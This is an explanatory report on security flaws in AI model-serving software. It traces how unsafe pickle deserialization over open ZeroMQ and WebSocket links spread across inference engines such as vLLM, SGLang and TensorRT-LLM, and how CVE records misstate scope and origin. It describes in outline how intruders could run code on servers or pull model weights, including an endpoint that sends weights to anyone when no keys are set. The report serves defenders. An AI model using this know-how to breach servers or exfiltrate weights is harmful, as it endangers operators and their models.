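# Copied code and shared libraries as a common point of failure in AI model serving

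## How a model is served and how its software is shared

Serving an AI model means running it after training so that people and other programs can send it requests and get answers back. The model is a set of weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. A program called an inference engine loads the weights and computes the answers. Serving also takes a good deal of other software, from the web framework that receives requests to the driver for the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Engineers call all of this software, including the engine, a serving stack.

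Very few operators write their whole stack themselves. Most of the parts come from open-source projects that reuse much of one another's code, so a single programming mistake can turn up in many places at once. The harm such a mistake does depends on what the server holds. A company can rebuild a broken server in a day or so, but it cannot take back a stolen copy of a frontier model, which is a model at or near the highest capability of its time.

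### From the web server to the GPU

vLLM, an open-source inference engine, is a convenient one to follow because its developers have written down the path a request takes. In vLLM's *Architecture Overview* the path starts at an API server, a process that receives requests over HTTP, the ordinary protocol of the web. A programmer who writes as hungchun0201, in *Life of a Request in vLLM V1*, followed one chat request through the source code and found FastAPI, a Python web framework, doing the receiving.

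The API server then splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a language model processes. If the request includes an image or a video, the same process loads it, using eight threads by default. A decoding library therefore handles a file from an unknown sender before any GPU starts work on the request.

Next the API server sends the prepared request to a process called the engine core through ZeroMQ, a messaging library that moves bytes between processes or machines. The engine core runs the scheduler, a loop that picks which requests advance at each step. It also manages the cache of intermediate results, so that the GPUs don't have to recompute the earlier part of a conversation. The engine core then passes the work to the worker processes, one for each GPU, which hold the weights and do the calculation. The resulting tokens return through the engine core to the API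 server, which turns them into text and streams it to the user.

Even a server with only four GPUs runs six of these processes: an API server, an engine core and four workers. With eight GPUs in four groups of two, the total is 17, and every API server has a link to every engine core. If a large model needs several machines, some of the traffic between processes crosses a network. Users never see these internal links, and a programmer can easily assume that only the engine's own processes will send anything over them.

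### Where the weights sit

The weights are stored as files on a local disk or in network storage. When the engine starts, each worker loads its share into GPU memory, normally through the machine's main memory, and the share stays there for as long as the model runs. An example in vLLM's documentation has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Sixteen 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold them, at roughly 50 gigabytes per GPU. vLLM splits the weights while creating the model, because otherwise every GPU would first have to load all 810 gigabytes.

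No single GPU in that example holds the whole model, but this gives limited protection because the complete files usually remain in storage, where the workers can read them. An operating system grants permissions to user accounts and processes, regardless of whether a given instruction serves the operator or an intruder. The engine needs permission to open the weight files in order to load them, so any code that an attacker manages to run inside the engine can open them too. Encrypting the disk does not help much here, since the engine needs the decrypted weights to work. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, described the consequence in general terms in a March 2026 note on SGLang, another open inference engine. It said that an attacker's code would run with the service's privileges and could then extract data or move to other machines.

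Operators can reduce this risk by running the API server under an account that has no access to the weight files, or by detaching the storage once the workers have finished loading. They can also limit outgoing traffic, since an attacker who can read the weights still has to transfer them out. Over a steady one-gigabit link, 810 gigabytes take a little under two hours. But operators have to set up these protections, and where one account runs every process, a vulnerability in any of them could give an attacker access to the weights.

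### The engines and what lies beneath them

*Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (Majidi, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) studied how open-source projects use five frameworks: vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, LMDeploy and FlashInfer. vLLM was the most widely used, and most projects relied on a single framework. FlashInfer is closer to a library of fast GPU routines than to a complete server, which fits the finding that projects often pair it with another framework.

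These engines have separate maintainers who compete on speed, but they depend on much of the same software. The model inside vLLM is a PyTorch object, and PyTorch is the library in which most researchers write neural networks. PyTorch does the arithmetic through CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on its GPUs, and CUDA relies on NVIDIA's driver. Operators commonly pack the engine into a container, which bundles a program with its libraries and runs it apart from other programs but shares the host machine's Linux kernel. An operator who switches from vLLM to SGLang therefore changes one layer near the top and still depends on the same PyTorch, CUDA, container software and Linux.

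### Five ways to share a flaw

Who has to fix a flaw depends on how the software is shared. When a developer copies a file from one project into another, fixing the original does not fix the copy. The maintainers of the second project have to fix their copy themselves. They may not notice the flaw for a long time, because their package list doesn't show where the file came from, and a scanner that checks package versions against known flaws won't detect it.

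Projects can also make the same mistake without sharing any code. Two teams might each write their own code for passing messages between processes and choose the same unsafe method. Each team must then find and repair its own version, because there is no common original to fix. A search for identical code will miss the shared mistake, but a researcher who has seen it once knows what to look for.

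A dependency is a separately maintained package that a program uses and can update. The package's maintainers fix a flaw once, and operators get the fix by updating, unless the engine's maintainers have tied the engine to an older version of the package. This is by far the quickest way for a fix to spread, but a malicious release can spread just as quickly. Dependencies also have their own dependencies. FastAPI builds on Starlette, for example, so an operator may be running Starlette without having chosen it.

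Some Python packages include their own copy of a library so that installation works on any machine. A fix to a bundled library has to pass through more people before it reaches the operator. After the library's maintainers publish the fix, the packager has to rebuild the package with the new copy, and the engine's maintainers may have to raise the version they require before the operator can install it. Updating the operating system's copy of the library does not fix the engine, because the engine does not use that copy.

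Many operators may run the same vendor's product, such as a GPU driver. If the source code is closed, only the vendor can fix it, and every operator has to wait. Customers who rent GPUs from a cloud company must then wait for that company to install the fix.

### Deserialization and pickle

Serving software often passes data between processes in an unsafe way, using Python's built-in pickle format. A running program keeps its data as objects in memory. To send an object to another process, it must convert the object into a string of bytes, and the receiver must rebuild the object from those bytes, a step called deserialization. Pickle is appealing because it handles a very large range of types, many of them automatically. JSON, the common text format for exchanging data, covers only some of Python's built-in types and, by default, none of the classes that programmers define themselves. With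 pickle, a programmer can connect a scheduler to its workers in a few minutes.

The manual for Python's *pickle* module warns that the module is not secure and that users should unpickle only data they trust. CERT/CC explains that a pickle file stores instructions for reconstructing an object along with the data, and the receiving program executes those instructions as it reads the file. Whoever controls the file can therefore choose what that program runs. Inspecting the object afterwards does not prevent an attack, because any malicious code has already run. Untrusted JSON does not by itself create this danger.

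Python's developers suggest signing pickled data where tampering is a concern, so that the receiver can reject anything not signed with the secret key. CERT/CC goes further and advises projects to avoid pickle and use JSON, XML or msgpack, a compact format that carries data without open-ended instructions. In hungchun0201's trace, vLLM's API server and engine core exchange msgpack messages.

Pickle behaves as its manual describes, so the flaw is in using it on a link that a stranger can reach. The same line of code may be nearly harmless between two processes on one machine but may give an intruder control of the server when the link listens on an open network port.

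### How to read a CVE entry and a CVSS score

A CVE is a public identifier for one known flaw. Organisations authorised to issue the identifiers, often the software's own maintainers or vendor, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The year in an identifier reflects when someone disclosed the flaw, reserved the number or published the record, so it does not show when the mistake was made. A record must name at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, and it should list the fixed versions. A project that copied the flawed code may therefore be missing from the record only because nobody has checked it.

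The rules also decide how many identifiers a shared flaw gets. Products that share the vulnerable code share one CVE. Products that each misuse a feature which has a safe use get one CVE apiece, and so do products where the authority cannot tell whether they share code. Updating a dependency to remove a flaw does not count as a new vulnerability in the product that uses it. The upshot is that one file pasted into ten engines might appear as a single entry, while a bad habit in ten engines should appear as ten. Neither number indicates how many servers are open to attack. (This version of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and the CVE Program does not apply changes retroactively, so older entries may follow older practice.)

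Severity scores come from the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS, 2023) of FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams. Scores run from 0 to 10, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 upwards critical. The base score reflects how close an attacker must get, whether the attack needs an account or another person's help, and how badly it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

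The base score describes a reasonable worst case. If an attack works only in a particular configuration, the analyst scores the system as though it were in that configuration. For example, the two network flaws in CERT/CC's SGLang note can be exploited only if the operator has switched on one of two specific features and the attacker knows the right port and can reach it. The base score would be the same even if few operators used those features or most kept the port behind a firewall. FIRST leaves adjusting for such conditions to each operator, who may, for instance, lower the attack vector from "network" to "adjacent" for machines on an isolated network. "Adjacent" still covers an intruder who has already broken into a neighbouring machine.

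The score for a flaw in a library also needs adjusting for each product that uses the library. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), written for the earlier version 3.1, gives the example of a library that converts images. An analyst scoring the library alone should assume that some program passes it untrusted images from a network. A product that opens only local files should get a lower score, and one that never calls the faulty function scores 0. A critical flaw in a dependency may therefore pose no danger in a given engine, but finding out requires reading the engine's code.

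Fewer people now do that work centrally. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the NVD, announced in April that it would stop routinely adding its own severity score when the issuing authority had already supplied one, and analyse only the CVEs that meet its priority criteria. Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. Many scores now come only from the issuing authority, which is often the project that wrote the flawed code.

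The scale also has no confidentiality rating above "high," so theft of an administrator's password and theft of a frontier model's weights can receive the same rating.

### Two meanings of "single point of failure"

People use the phrase "single point of failure" for two different problems in model serving. One is a flaw that exposes many operators because they all run the same code. The other is a component that, if compromised, exposes one operator's model weights.

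How many operators a flaw affects does not determine whether it exposes model weights. A flaw in an engine that one company wrote and only that company uses threatens no other operator, but it may still lead directly to the company's weights. A flaw in a web framework used by thousands of operators affects all of them, but if each runs the framework in a process with no access to weight files, the flaw alone does not expose their weights. More varied software across operators would limit how many a shared flaw affects. Protecting one operator's weights requires barriers inside its own systems, whatever its competitors run.

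An operator's barriers can fail together when they share parts. If the gateway that checks users' credentials and the engine behind it use the same web framework, one bug may defeat both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Containers have the same weakness, because two containers on one machine depend on the same Linux kernel to keep them apart.

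## ShadowMQ, a flaw copied between inference engines

In September 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, examined Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework for building applications on its Llama models, introduced that July. Besides its public interface, the framework ran a second server that its own processes used to exchange data through ZeroMQ. That server accepted connections without credentials and read whatever arrived as pickle, so anyone who could reach its port could run code on the machine.

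The mistake was a single call to recv_pyobj, a convenience function in pyzmq, the library through which Python programs use ZeroMQ. The function takes bytes off a connection and passes them straight to pickle. According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, an account of the Llama Stack case, it is two lines long and about eight years old. Oligo raised it with pyzmq's maintainer, who agreed that nobody should use it "except for trusted sources, just like pickle itself", but added that Meta, not pyzmq, had chosen to run it on an open connection. pyzmq's maintainers then added a warning to the documentation and changed their examples to send signed data.

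Meta received the report on 29 September and on 10 October released version 0.0.41 of Llama Stack, which uses JSON in place of pickle. The CVE followed two weeks later. The flaw exposed only operators who used Meta's own reference engine, not those who had connected Llama Stack to an outside service such as Amazon's Bedrock. Meta scored the flaw 6.3, which is medium, while Snyk, a company that sells vulnerability scanners, scored it 9.8. For operators who sort repairs by score, the flaw's priority would have depended on which score they used. Meta's CVE record, copied in GCVE's *CVE-2024-50050* (2024), marks the end of the affected range with a code revision instead of a release number, which gives little usable information to scanners that compare release numbers.

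### Five more projects

The researchers then looked for the same flaw in other engines and published their results in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. They found unauthenticated ZeroMQ connections that passed data to pickle in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang, Max Server (an inference server from Modular) and Sarathi-Serve (a research framework from Microsoft). The flaws in TensorRT-LLM, vLLM and Max Server have CVE records, so there is little doubt they were real. But the records often describe a narrower problem than Oligo Security does, and for vLLM the two accounts contradict each other.

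Oligo's researchers list the vLLM flaw, CVE-2025-30165, as critical and say vLLM fixed it by replacing its old engine, V0, with a new one, V1. But the maintainers decided not to fix it, according to their description in NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*. They considered the necessary change "fairly invasive". V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and the flaw affected only deployments in which several machines share the calculation for one model, which the maintainers did not expect to be common. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages, gives the flaw a score of 8.0, which is high but not critical.

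In such a deployment, the secondary vLLM machines connect to one primary machine and unpickle the data it sends. Because the secondaries open the connection, an attacker has to control the primary or divert its traffic from within the same local network, which is why the score assumes an "adjacent" attacker. The maintainers described the flaw as an escalation point, meaning that an intruder who already controls one machine can use the flaw to take over the rest.

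They advised keeping the machines on a secure network. vLLM's *Security* guide likewise calls all traffic between machines "insecure by default" and tells operators to isolate it. Isolation is a good defence against outsiders, but it does very little once an intruder controls the primary machine, because the primary has to be on the isolated network for the deployment to work.

V1 was not a response to the report either. The vLLM team announced it in January 2025, more than three months before the CVE, as a redesign to simplify the code and make it faster (reproduced in Red Hat's *vLLM V1 Alpha*, 2025). V1 happened not to have the unsafe link. According to the release notes (vLLM, 2025), version 0.9.2, released in July, was the last with the old engine, V0, intact. vLLM finished removing V0, and the flaw with it, in version 0.11.0.

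OSV lists 0.8.5.post1 as the last affected version, probably because it was the newest release when the record came out in May 2025. If the maintainers kept to their decision, operators who switched V0 back on in 0.9.2 still had the flaw, and a scanner relying on OSV's range would not have flagged it.

The advisories for TensorRT-LLM and Max Server also make narrower claims than Oligo does. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), published on 29 April, gives the TensorRT-LLM flaw a score of 8.8 and lists a fix in version 0.18.2. NVIDIA wrote that an attacker needs "local access" to the server, a phrase repeated in GCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025), and the 8.8 assumes a local attacker. Oligo's researchers describe the flaw as remotely exploitable and cite a critical score of 9.3, which they attribute to NVD. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025), the Max Server flaw affects only servers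 where the operator has switched on an experimental feature, an agent for the cache of intermediate results. The ShadowMQ report does not mention this condition. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), an entry kept by Croatia's computer emergency team, gives the flaw a score of 8.4, again assuming a local attacker.

Whether "local" is accurate depends on whether the operator or the software has opened the link to the network. The scores may therefore understate the danger to a careless deployment, while Oligo's label of remote code execution overstates it for a careful one.

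Oligo's researchers say Modular repaired the flaw in June 2025. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-60455* (2025), shows that an identifier was not reserved until 26 September and that the entry became public on 18 November, about five months after the repair.

SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no CVE for these flaws when Oligo Security published its report. According to Oligo, SGLang's maintainers accepted the analysis but only partly fixed the flaws, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable. Oligo's report is the only first-hand account for Sarathi-Serve.

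| Project | CVE | Score | Made public | Repair | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 (Meta), 9.8 (Snyk) | October 2024 | JSON replaces pickle | Safe from version 0.0.41 |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | 8.8 | April 2025 | Message authentication added, pickle kept | Safe from 0.18.2, but with later flaws of the same class |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | 8.0 | May 2025 | None in V0; V1 replaces it | V0 gone since 0.11.0 |
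| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | 8.4 | November 2025 | msgpack replaces pickle | Safe from 25.6 |
| SGLang | None at the time of the report | None | November 2025 | Incomplete | Move to msgpack unfinished in July 2026 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None | None | November 2025 | None | Vulnerable in November 2025 |

### What each repair stops

Meta and Modular removed the danger from the link by replacing pickle with JSON and msgpack, which carry only data. NVIDIA kept pickle and added an HMAC, a short code that the sender computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver checks the code before reading anything else, so an attacker without the key can no longer get a message to pickle. An intruder who has taken over one of the participating processes probably still can, because that process needs the key to send messages. The check also protects only the links that have it. The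 security company Corgea has since described further deserialization flaws in TensorRT-LLM.

SGLang's developers debated the same choice in March 2026, while repairing later pickle flaws in their engine. In *fix(security): replace unsafe pickle.loads with SafeUnpickler for CVE-2026-3989*, zwang86 (2026) proposed the smallest change that might work, a filter that lets pickle rebuild only approved types. One reviewer asked how much time the filter would add, which was less than half a microsecond per message. Another objected that attackers can get around such a filter however strict its list of approved types is. zwang86 then removed the filter from the network links and kept it only for a script that developers run by hand.

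That left msgpack or NVIDIA's method. The contributor preferred msgpack because it cannot run code, but some messages contained PyTorch tensors, the arrays of numbers that models work on, and msgpack cannot carry those without extra work. The reviewer preferred an HMAC because it would cover every pickle link in the engine without anyone rewriting the messages. The reviewer believed that TensorRT-LLM generates its key once at startup and distributes it to the participating machines. A third developer approved the change but thought the flaws were less severe than their CVEs suggested, because inference services usually run on a guarded private network. CERT/CC reported that by July 2026 the maintainers had begun converting SGLang to msgpack but had not finished, and operators still had to turn pickle off themselves.

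The argument about private networks appears in both vLLM's advisory and SGLang's discussion. It is reasonable for a small operator whose servers sit behind a firewall, but much weaker for anyone who expects a capable intruder to get through, because these links connect the machines that hold the model.

### How many servers were open

Oligo Security reports finding thousands of unencrypted ZeroMQ connections exposed on the public internet, "some clearly belonging to production inference servers". It does not give an exact number, or say how many of the servers ran an inference engine or how many passed what they received to pickle. ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library with many uses outside AI, so an open ZeroMQ port suggests poor network security but does not by itself show this flaw. The count is especially uninformative about vLLM, because the vulnerable machine was the one making the connection,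 and a survey of listening ports finds the machine that accepts it.

To convey the possible damage, the researchers also list about two dozen adopters of SGLang from its GitHub page, including xAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. A company can use SGLang without enabling an affected feature or exposing a port, and the researchers give no evidence that any of the listed companies did either.

The report ends by describing how the company's product detects ShadowMQ attacks, so the company gains if customers think the problem is common. That is a good reason to set aside the vague count, but not to doubt the flaws, which the maintainers of most of the affected projects confirmed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA assessed the TensorRT-LLM flaw on the day its CVE came out in May 2025 and recorded no known exploitation, according to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025). That assessment reflects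 only what was known at the time, and an attack on an internal link that nobody monitors could easily go unnoticed.

### Where the flaw came from

Oligo's researchers used "root cause" to mean the unsafe combination of ZeroMQ and pickle. Their report begins with Meta because they first noticed the combination there. The Hacker News, a security news site, described the Llama Stack flaw as the root cause and the others as the same pattern recurring elsewhere, which could easily lead readers to conclude that the bad code started at Meta and spread.

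The best evidence of copying is in SGLang, whose vulnerable file opens with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". The researchers found the same unsafe logic in both projects. They also say that Modular borrowed logic from both, though they quote no comment or matching passage as evidence. They report a nearly identical pattern in TensorRT-LLM and Sarathi-Serve but don't trace it to a particular project. None of the copying they document starts from Llama Stack.

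The dates make a Meta origin even less likely. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, vLLM's maintainers link to the code responsible for their flaw, in a file that handles broadcasts between processes. A vLLM developer, youkaichao (2024), in *[Core][Distributed] add shm broadcast*, proposed a faster way to broadcast Python objects through shared memory, and the project merged it on 21 June 2024, the month before Meta introduced Llama Stack. The unsafe network link may have come slightly later, since the affected versions begin with 0.5.2. Even so, vLLM and Llama Stack acquired the flaw at roughly the same time, and nothing in either project's advisory suggests that one took it from the other.

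Release dates can, however, point to the wrong origin. In *V0Finder* (2021), Woo, Lee and colleagues studied how often official records name the wrong origin for a flaw. ("V0" stands for "vulnerability zero", by analogy with patient zero, and is unrelated to vLLM's engine.) They collected 5,671 CVEs, mostly from NVD, and searched a large pool of open-source code for functions similar to the vulnerable ones. For each pair of affected programs, they worked out which had reused the other's code, mainly from folder names and accompanying files, and then followed the chain back to its start. They also tried simply picking the affected program with the earliest release date. The two methods disagreed on 264 CVEs, and the date gave the wrong answer for 244 of them. In one case, developers had added a vulnerable audio library to an old release of their program seven years after that release came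 out, so the program appeared to be older than the flaw it had copied.

Their method identified the true origin with 98 per cent precision where several programs shared a flaw. The official record named the wrong program in 96 of the CVEs. Of the copies of those flaws, 64 per cent were still vulnerable in the latest version of the software that contained them, compared with 15 per cent where the record was right. Developers who did remove a copy took an average of 521 days after the CVE came out, compared with 308 where the record was right. Some of this gap may arise because a flaw whose origin is hard to identify may sit in an obscure or abandoned library, which people would be slow to repair even if the record were right.

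Woo and colleagues describe a case that shows how this happens. In 2017, Android's developers reported an image-decoding flaw as a flaw in Android, but it came from a small library called JPEG-compressor. Projects that had taken the library directly had no reason to read an Android advisory. The researchers found that every affected program in their graph except Android still had the vulnerable code. Similarly, developers who adapted vLLM's file and never used Llama Stack could believe that ShadowMQ came from Meta and conclude that the warning does not apply to them.

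Some of the engines may not have copied the flaw from another program. In 70 of the CVEs that Woo and colleagues studied, several programs had the same flaw without copying it, because the weakness was in the algorithm they all implemented. Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM look closer to this pattern. pyzmq's function had been available to all the engines' developers for about eight years, with a convenient name and no prominent warning. Oligo Security adds that code-writing tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples whether or not they are safe. The evidence fits a short line of copying from vLLM to SGLang and probably on to Modular, with other teams making the same choice independently.

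If SGLang's file was a copy, vLLM's CVE should have covered it, because the CVE Program assigns a single identifier to a flaw in shared code. But OSV's entry for that CVE lists only vLLM, so anyone who looked up SGLang there would not have found the flaw.

### Why a fix does not follow the copies

*Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage*, a 2021 paper, concludes that developers whose projects contain copied code are unlikely to hear of a critical flaw in it, because a pasted file doesn't appear in a project's list of dependencies. Reid, Jahanshahi and Mockus measured how often this happens in *The Extent of Orphan Vulnerabilities from Code Reuse in Open Source Software* (2022). They call a flaw "orphaned" when the original project has fixed it but a copy elsewhere still has it.

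The researchers used World of Code, a collection of nearly all public open-source code, including its history. Their tool starts with the change that repaired a flaw, gathers every earlier version of the file, and searches the collection for projects containing an identical copy of any of them. It then checks whether the newest version of each project still has the vulnerable file. They picked four flaws in widely copied software, two in the encryption library OpenSSL, one in the image library libpng and one in a compression package for the Go programming language.

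They found 63,441 projects that still held a vulnerable version of libpng more than three years after the fix, and 458 that had moved to a fixed version. Many of the 63,441 were dormant or were forks, which are copies of a whole project that people often make just to contribute a change. Removing dormant projects, forks and duplicates left 1,457. NVD rates the flaw as critical, though a program can contain the file without ever using the faulty part.

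The researchers drew 88 of these at random, found that 82 were still vulnerable, and sent each maintainer a patch. Seven accepted it within two weeks and one updated libpng instead. Two replied that they would keep the vulnerable code, and the remaining 72 did not answer. Two weeks is a short time for a volunteer project, but the low response suggests that notifying maintainers is not enough to get the copies fixed. Dependabot, GitHub's warning tool, had flagged none of the copies. It was running on several of the projects and had reported other problems in them, but it checks only declared dependencies, and these projects had copied libpng's files into their code.

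Publicity helps repairs spread. The second case was Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that made international news in 2014. Seven years later, 3,156 projects had the repaired file and 121 had the vulnerable one. Of those 121, 113 had seen no activity since before the repair. ShadowMQ has had far less attention, so the more recent OpenSSL flaw is a closer comparison. For that flaw, 1,614 projects had the vulnerable file and 11 had the repaired one. The researchers grouped the forks, which reduced the 1,614 to 132, and four of those had more than 10,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. But OpenSSL had published the repair only that spring, so some maintainers had had little time to act.

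Reid and colleagues searched only for identical files, so they missed any copy that someone had edited before first saving it, and there were probably many. Woo and colleagues also searched for altered copies and found about twice as many of these as exact ones. Without the altered copies, they would have missed the origin of 31 per cent of their CVEs. Engine developers usually change names and add features when they adapt a file, as "Adapted from vLLM" implies, so a search for exact copies would probably miss the result.

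ShadowMQ adds a difficulty that neither study covers, because vLLM's maintainers decided not to repair the flawed file and moved their users to another engine, V1. OpenSSL and libpng each published a repaired file that could replace an old copy. Even if SGLang's developers had been watching vLLM closely, they would have found no patch to copy, and they could not adopt V1 without giving up their own design.

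A fix can also be lost after it has been applied. Redis, a widely used in-memory database, contains a copy of the programming language Lua. In 2015 the Redis team fixed a flaw in that copy, believing that it affected only Redis. Three years later they updated Lua for security reasons and reintroduced the vulnerable code, which remained until Woo and colleagues reported it and the team accepted a patch in 2020. In April 2026, on a branch of SGLang, someone merging two versions of the code accidentally dropped 137 lines, including the safe loading function that zwang86 had added the month before. The main version still had the function, and a developer noticed the loss within weeks.

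## Unsafe deserialization again in 2026

ShadowMQ became public in November 2025. Over the following year, researchers disclosed the same kind of flaw in the open-source model-serving projects SGLang, KTransformers, LightLLM, LMDeploy and LMCache. SGLang's developers had the most warning, because Oligo Security had already reported unsafe links in their engine. CERT/CC still issued four notes on SGLang between March and July 2026, covering thirteen flaws, eight of which involve unsafe deserialization.

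### Four notes on SGLang

The note of 12 March covers two network flaws and one flaw in a script. One network flaw was in the module that generates images and video, and the other was in a feature that runs the image-reading part of a model separately from the rest. A server was exposed to these two flaws only if its operator had switched on the module or the feature. Orca Security, a cloud security company, found both in February and traced the first to a code change of 5 November 2025. SGLang's developers had therefore added a new unsafe link in the same month that Oligo described the old ones. The module had a setting for the address on which the link should listen, but the code ignored it and accepted connections on every network interface.

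According to Orca, the maintainers did not respond to anyone in the five weeks before publication, although CERT/CC wrote to them directly and sought help from CISA. CERT/CC wrote a patch that restricted the link to the local machine and replaced pickle with msgpack, but kept pickle as a fallback for messages that msgpack could not read. Orca's researcher pointed out that an attacker's message could still reach pickle through the fallback, so only the restriction to the local machine would have stopped remote attacks.

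A week after the note came out, zwang86 proposed the change that ended up fixing only the script. CERT/CC says version 0.5.10, released on 5 April, fixes all three flaws, but zwang86's change is the only code change its note links to. Another change may have fixed the two network flaws in the nine days between the merge and the release. After the merge, CERT/CC's coordinator thanked the developers in the public discussion and asked for someone to join the centre's reporting platform.

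The request does not seem to have worked. On 18 May, CERT/CC published *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026), which described three more flaws. It had notified SGLang of them on 2 April and received no statement. One was in the scheduler of the image and video module, which read pickle data from a different network link from the one in the March note. Another was in an optional feature that lets users send their own function for adjusting the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. The server rebuilt the function with dill, an extension of pickle, without checking it. The third did not involve pickle and let an attacker write files anywhere the server had write permission.

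Antiproof, the security group that found the three flaws, had told the maintainers about them on 10 March. It had also independently found the image module's earlier flaw, a day before Orca published it. Two teams found that flaw within five weeks of each other, so an attacker could probably have found it too.

CERT/CC had no patch for the May flaws. releasealert.dev's *CVE History*, a list of flaws by version, gives 0.5.12 as the last affected version. That was the newest release when the note came out, so the list does not show that later versions are safe.

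On 16 July, CERT/CC published *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). The flaw is in SGLang's optional backup system for large models made up of many smaller networks, called experts, which an engine can spread over several GPUs. The backup system opened a ZeroMQ link on a network address, required no credentials and passed what it received to pickle. *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 9.1. Again, the maintainers did not reply and CERT/CC knew of no patch.

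The note of 30 July is the most serious. It lists six flaws, most of which an attacker could exploit without logging in, and CERT/CC said its attempts to coordinate with the project were unsuccessful. Three of the six allow remote code execution. One is in the loading of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular task. Another arises when the engine loads weights from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and falls back to an unsafe loading method. The third works only if the operator has switched on an optional debugging tool. The other flaws can expose internal files and services through image links, reveal the server's access keys when the operator has set only an administrator key, and leak the model.

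The last of these, CVE-2026-15978, affects servers with no access keys configured. SGLang can send its weights to other machines over the network, probably because training systems need to keep several copies of a model synchronized. On these servers, an outsider could start that transfer and receive all the weights. The attacker does not need to run any code on the server, so some of the barriers described earlier would not help. For example, keeping the API server away from the weight files does nothing when the engine sends the weights from the GPUs. Requiring a key or blocking outgoing connections would help.

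None of the six had a patch on 30 July, but the project was active. SGLang (2026) lists seven releases in the following three months, ending with 0.5.23 on 30 October. CERT/CC acknowledged in July that the developers had begun replacing pickle, but they did not answer its messages, so operators had no statement from the project about which release was safe. In November, intruders broke into the company NEAR AI through SGLang.

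### Four other projects

LightLLM, KTransformers and LMDeploy are inference engines. LMCache stores engines' intermediate results so that several engines can reuse them. All four had a flaw in a mode that operators choose for larger or more complicated deployments.

| Project | CVE | Score | What exposes the server | Made public | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightLLM | CVE-2026-26220 | 9.3 | Split serving | February 2026 | Affected up to 1.1.0; no fixed release named |
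| KTransformers | CVE-2026-26210 and CVE-2026-63767 | 9.3 | A multi-user serving mode | April and July 2026 | Affected up to 0.6.3; fixed in later source code |
| LMDeploy | CVE-2026-76850 | 9.3 | Split serving | July 2026 | Safe from 0.16.0 |
| LMCache | CVE-2026-105192 | 9.8 | A cache server on a network address | October 2026 | No fix as of 7 October 2026 |

In split serving, some machines read the user's prompt (prefill) and others write the answer (decode). The two steps load a GPU differently, so separating them can make better use of the hardware, but the machines then have to exchange messages. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) reports that the machine coordinating the two groups in LightLLM deserialized pickle data from anyone who could connect to it. Both that entry and Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-26220* (2026) record that the messages arrived over WebSocket, a web technology for keeping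 a connection open. A search for only the ShadowMQ combination of ZeroMQ and pickle would have missed this flaw.

KTransformers runs large models on a mix of CPUs and GPUs. In one serving mode, its scheduler accepted ZeroMQ connections on every network interface and unpickled what it received, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26210 Detail*. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026), published in April, ends the affected range at version 0.5.3. In July, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) extended the range to 0.6.3 for what appears to be the same connection. Anyone relying only on the first record would have concluded that the versions after 0.5.3 were safe.

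LMDeploy's flaw, described in VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* (2026), involved the same pyzmq function as Llama Stack's. The engine connected to an address supplied in a request, so an outsider could make it fetch a message from a machine they chose. Because the engine opened the connection, a firewall that blocks incoming connections to the internal link does not stop this. The server required no access key by default, and VulnCheck lists every version from 0.9.2 up to but not including 0.16.0 as affected when split serving is on. Version 0.16.0 uses JSON instead of pickle, according to the repair guide *CVE-2026-76850*. The flaw was public for three weeks before it had a CVE, so a scanner that relies on CVE records could not have flagged it in that time.

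LMCache had no fixed version when its flaw became public. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported on 7 October that the flaw affected releases from 0.3.9, which came out in October 2025, to 0.5.5, then the latest. The release candidates for 0.5.6 also had it, although the developers had closed a different opening in them by limiting an administrative server to the local machine. JFrog, the software security company that found the flaw, could only suggest a workaround of keeping the cache server off any network that strangers can reach. No fix has been reported since then.

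### Safe defaults and open examples

LMCache's cache server listens only on the local machine unless the operator gives it a network address. A copy of LMCache that runs inside a single vLLM process does not open the link. Listening only locally is a safe default by the usual standard, but the project's example configuration for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, makes the server listen on every network interface. In the project's official containers, the process runs as root, the account with full permissions.

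The same gap explains a disagreement over the SGLang scheduler flaw. CERT/CC wrote that the link was open to the network by default. Antiproof found that the code's default was local, but that every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide opened the server to all interfaces. SGLang's ready-made Docker configuration also let the container share the host's network. Antiproof is right about the code, but CERT/CC's description is closer to what operators get when they follow the instructions.

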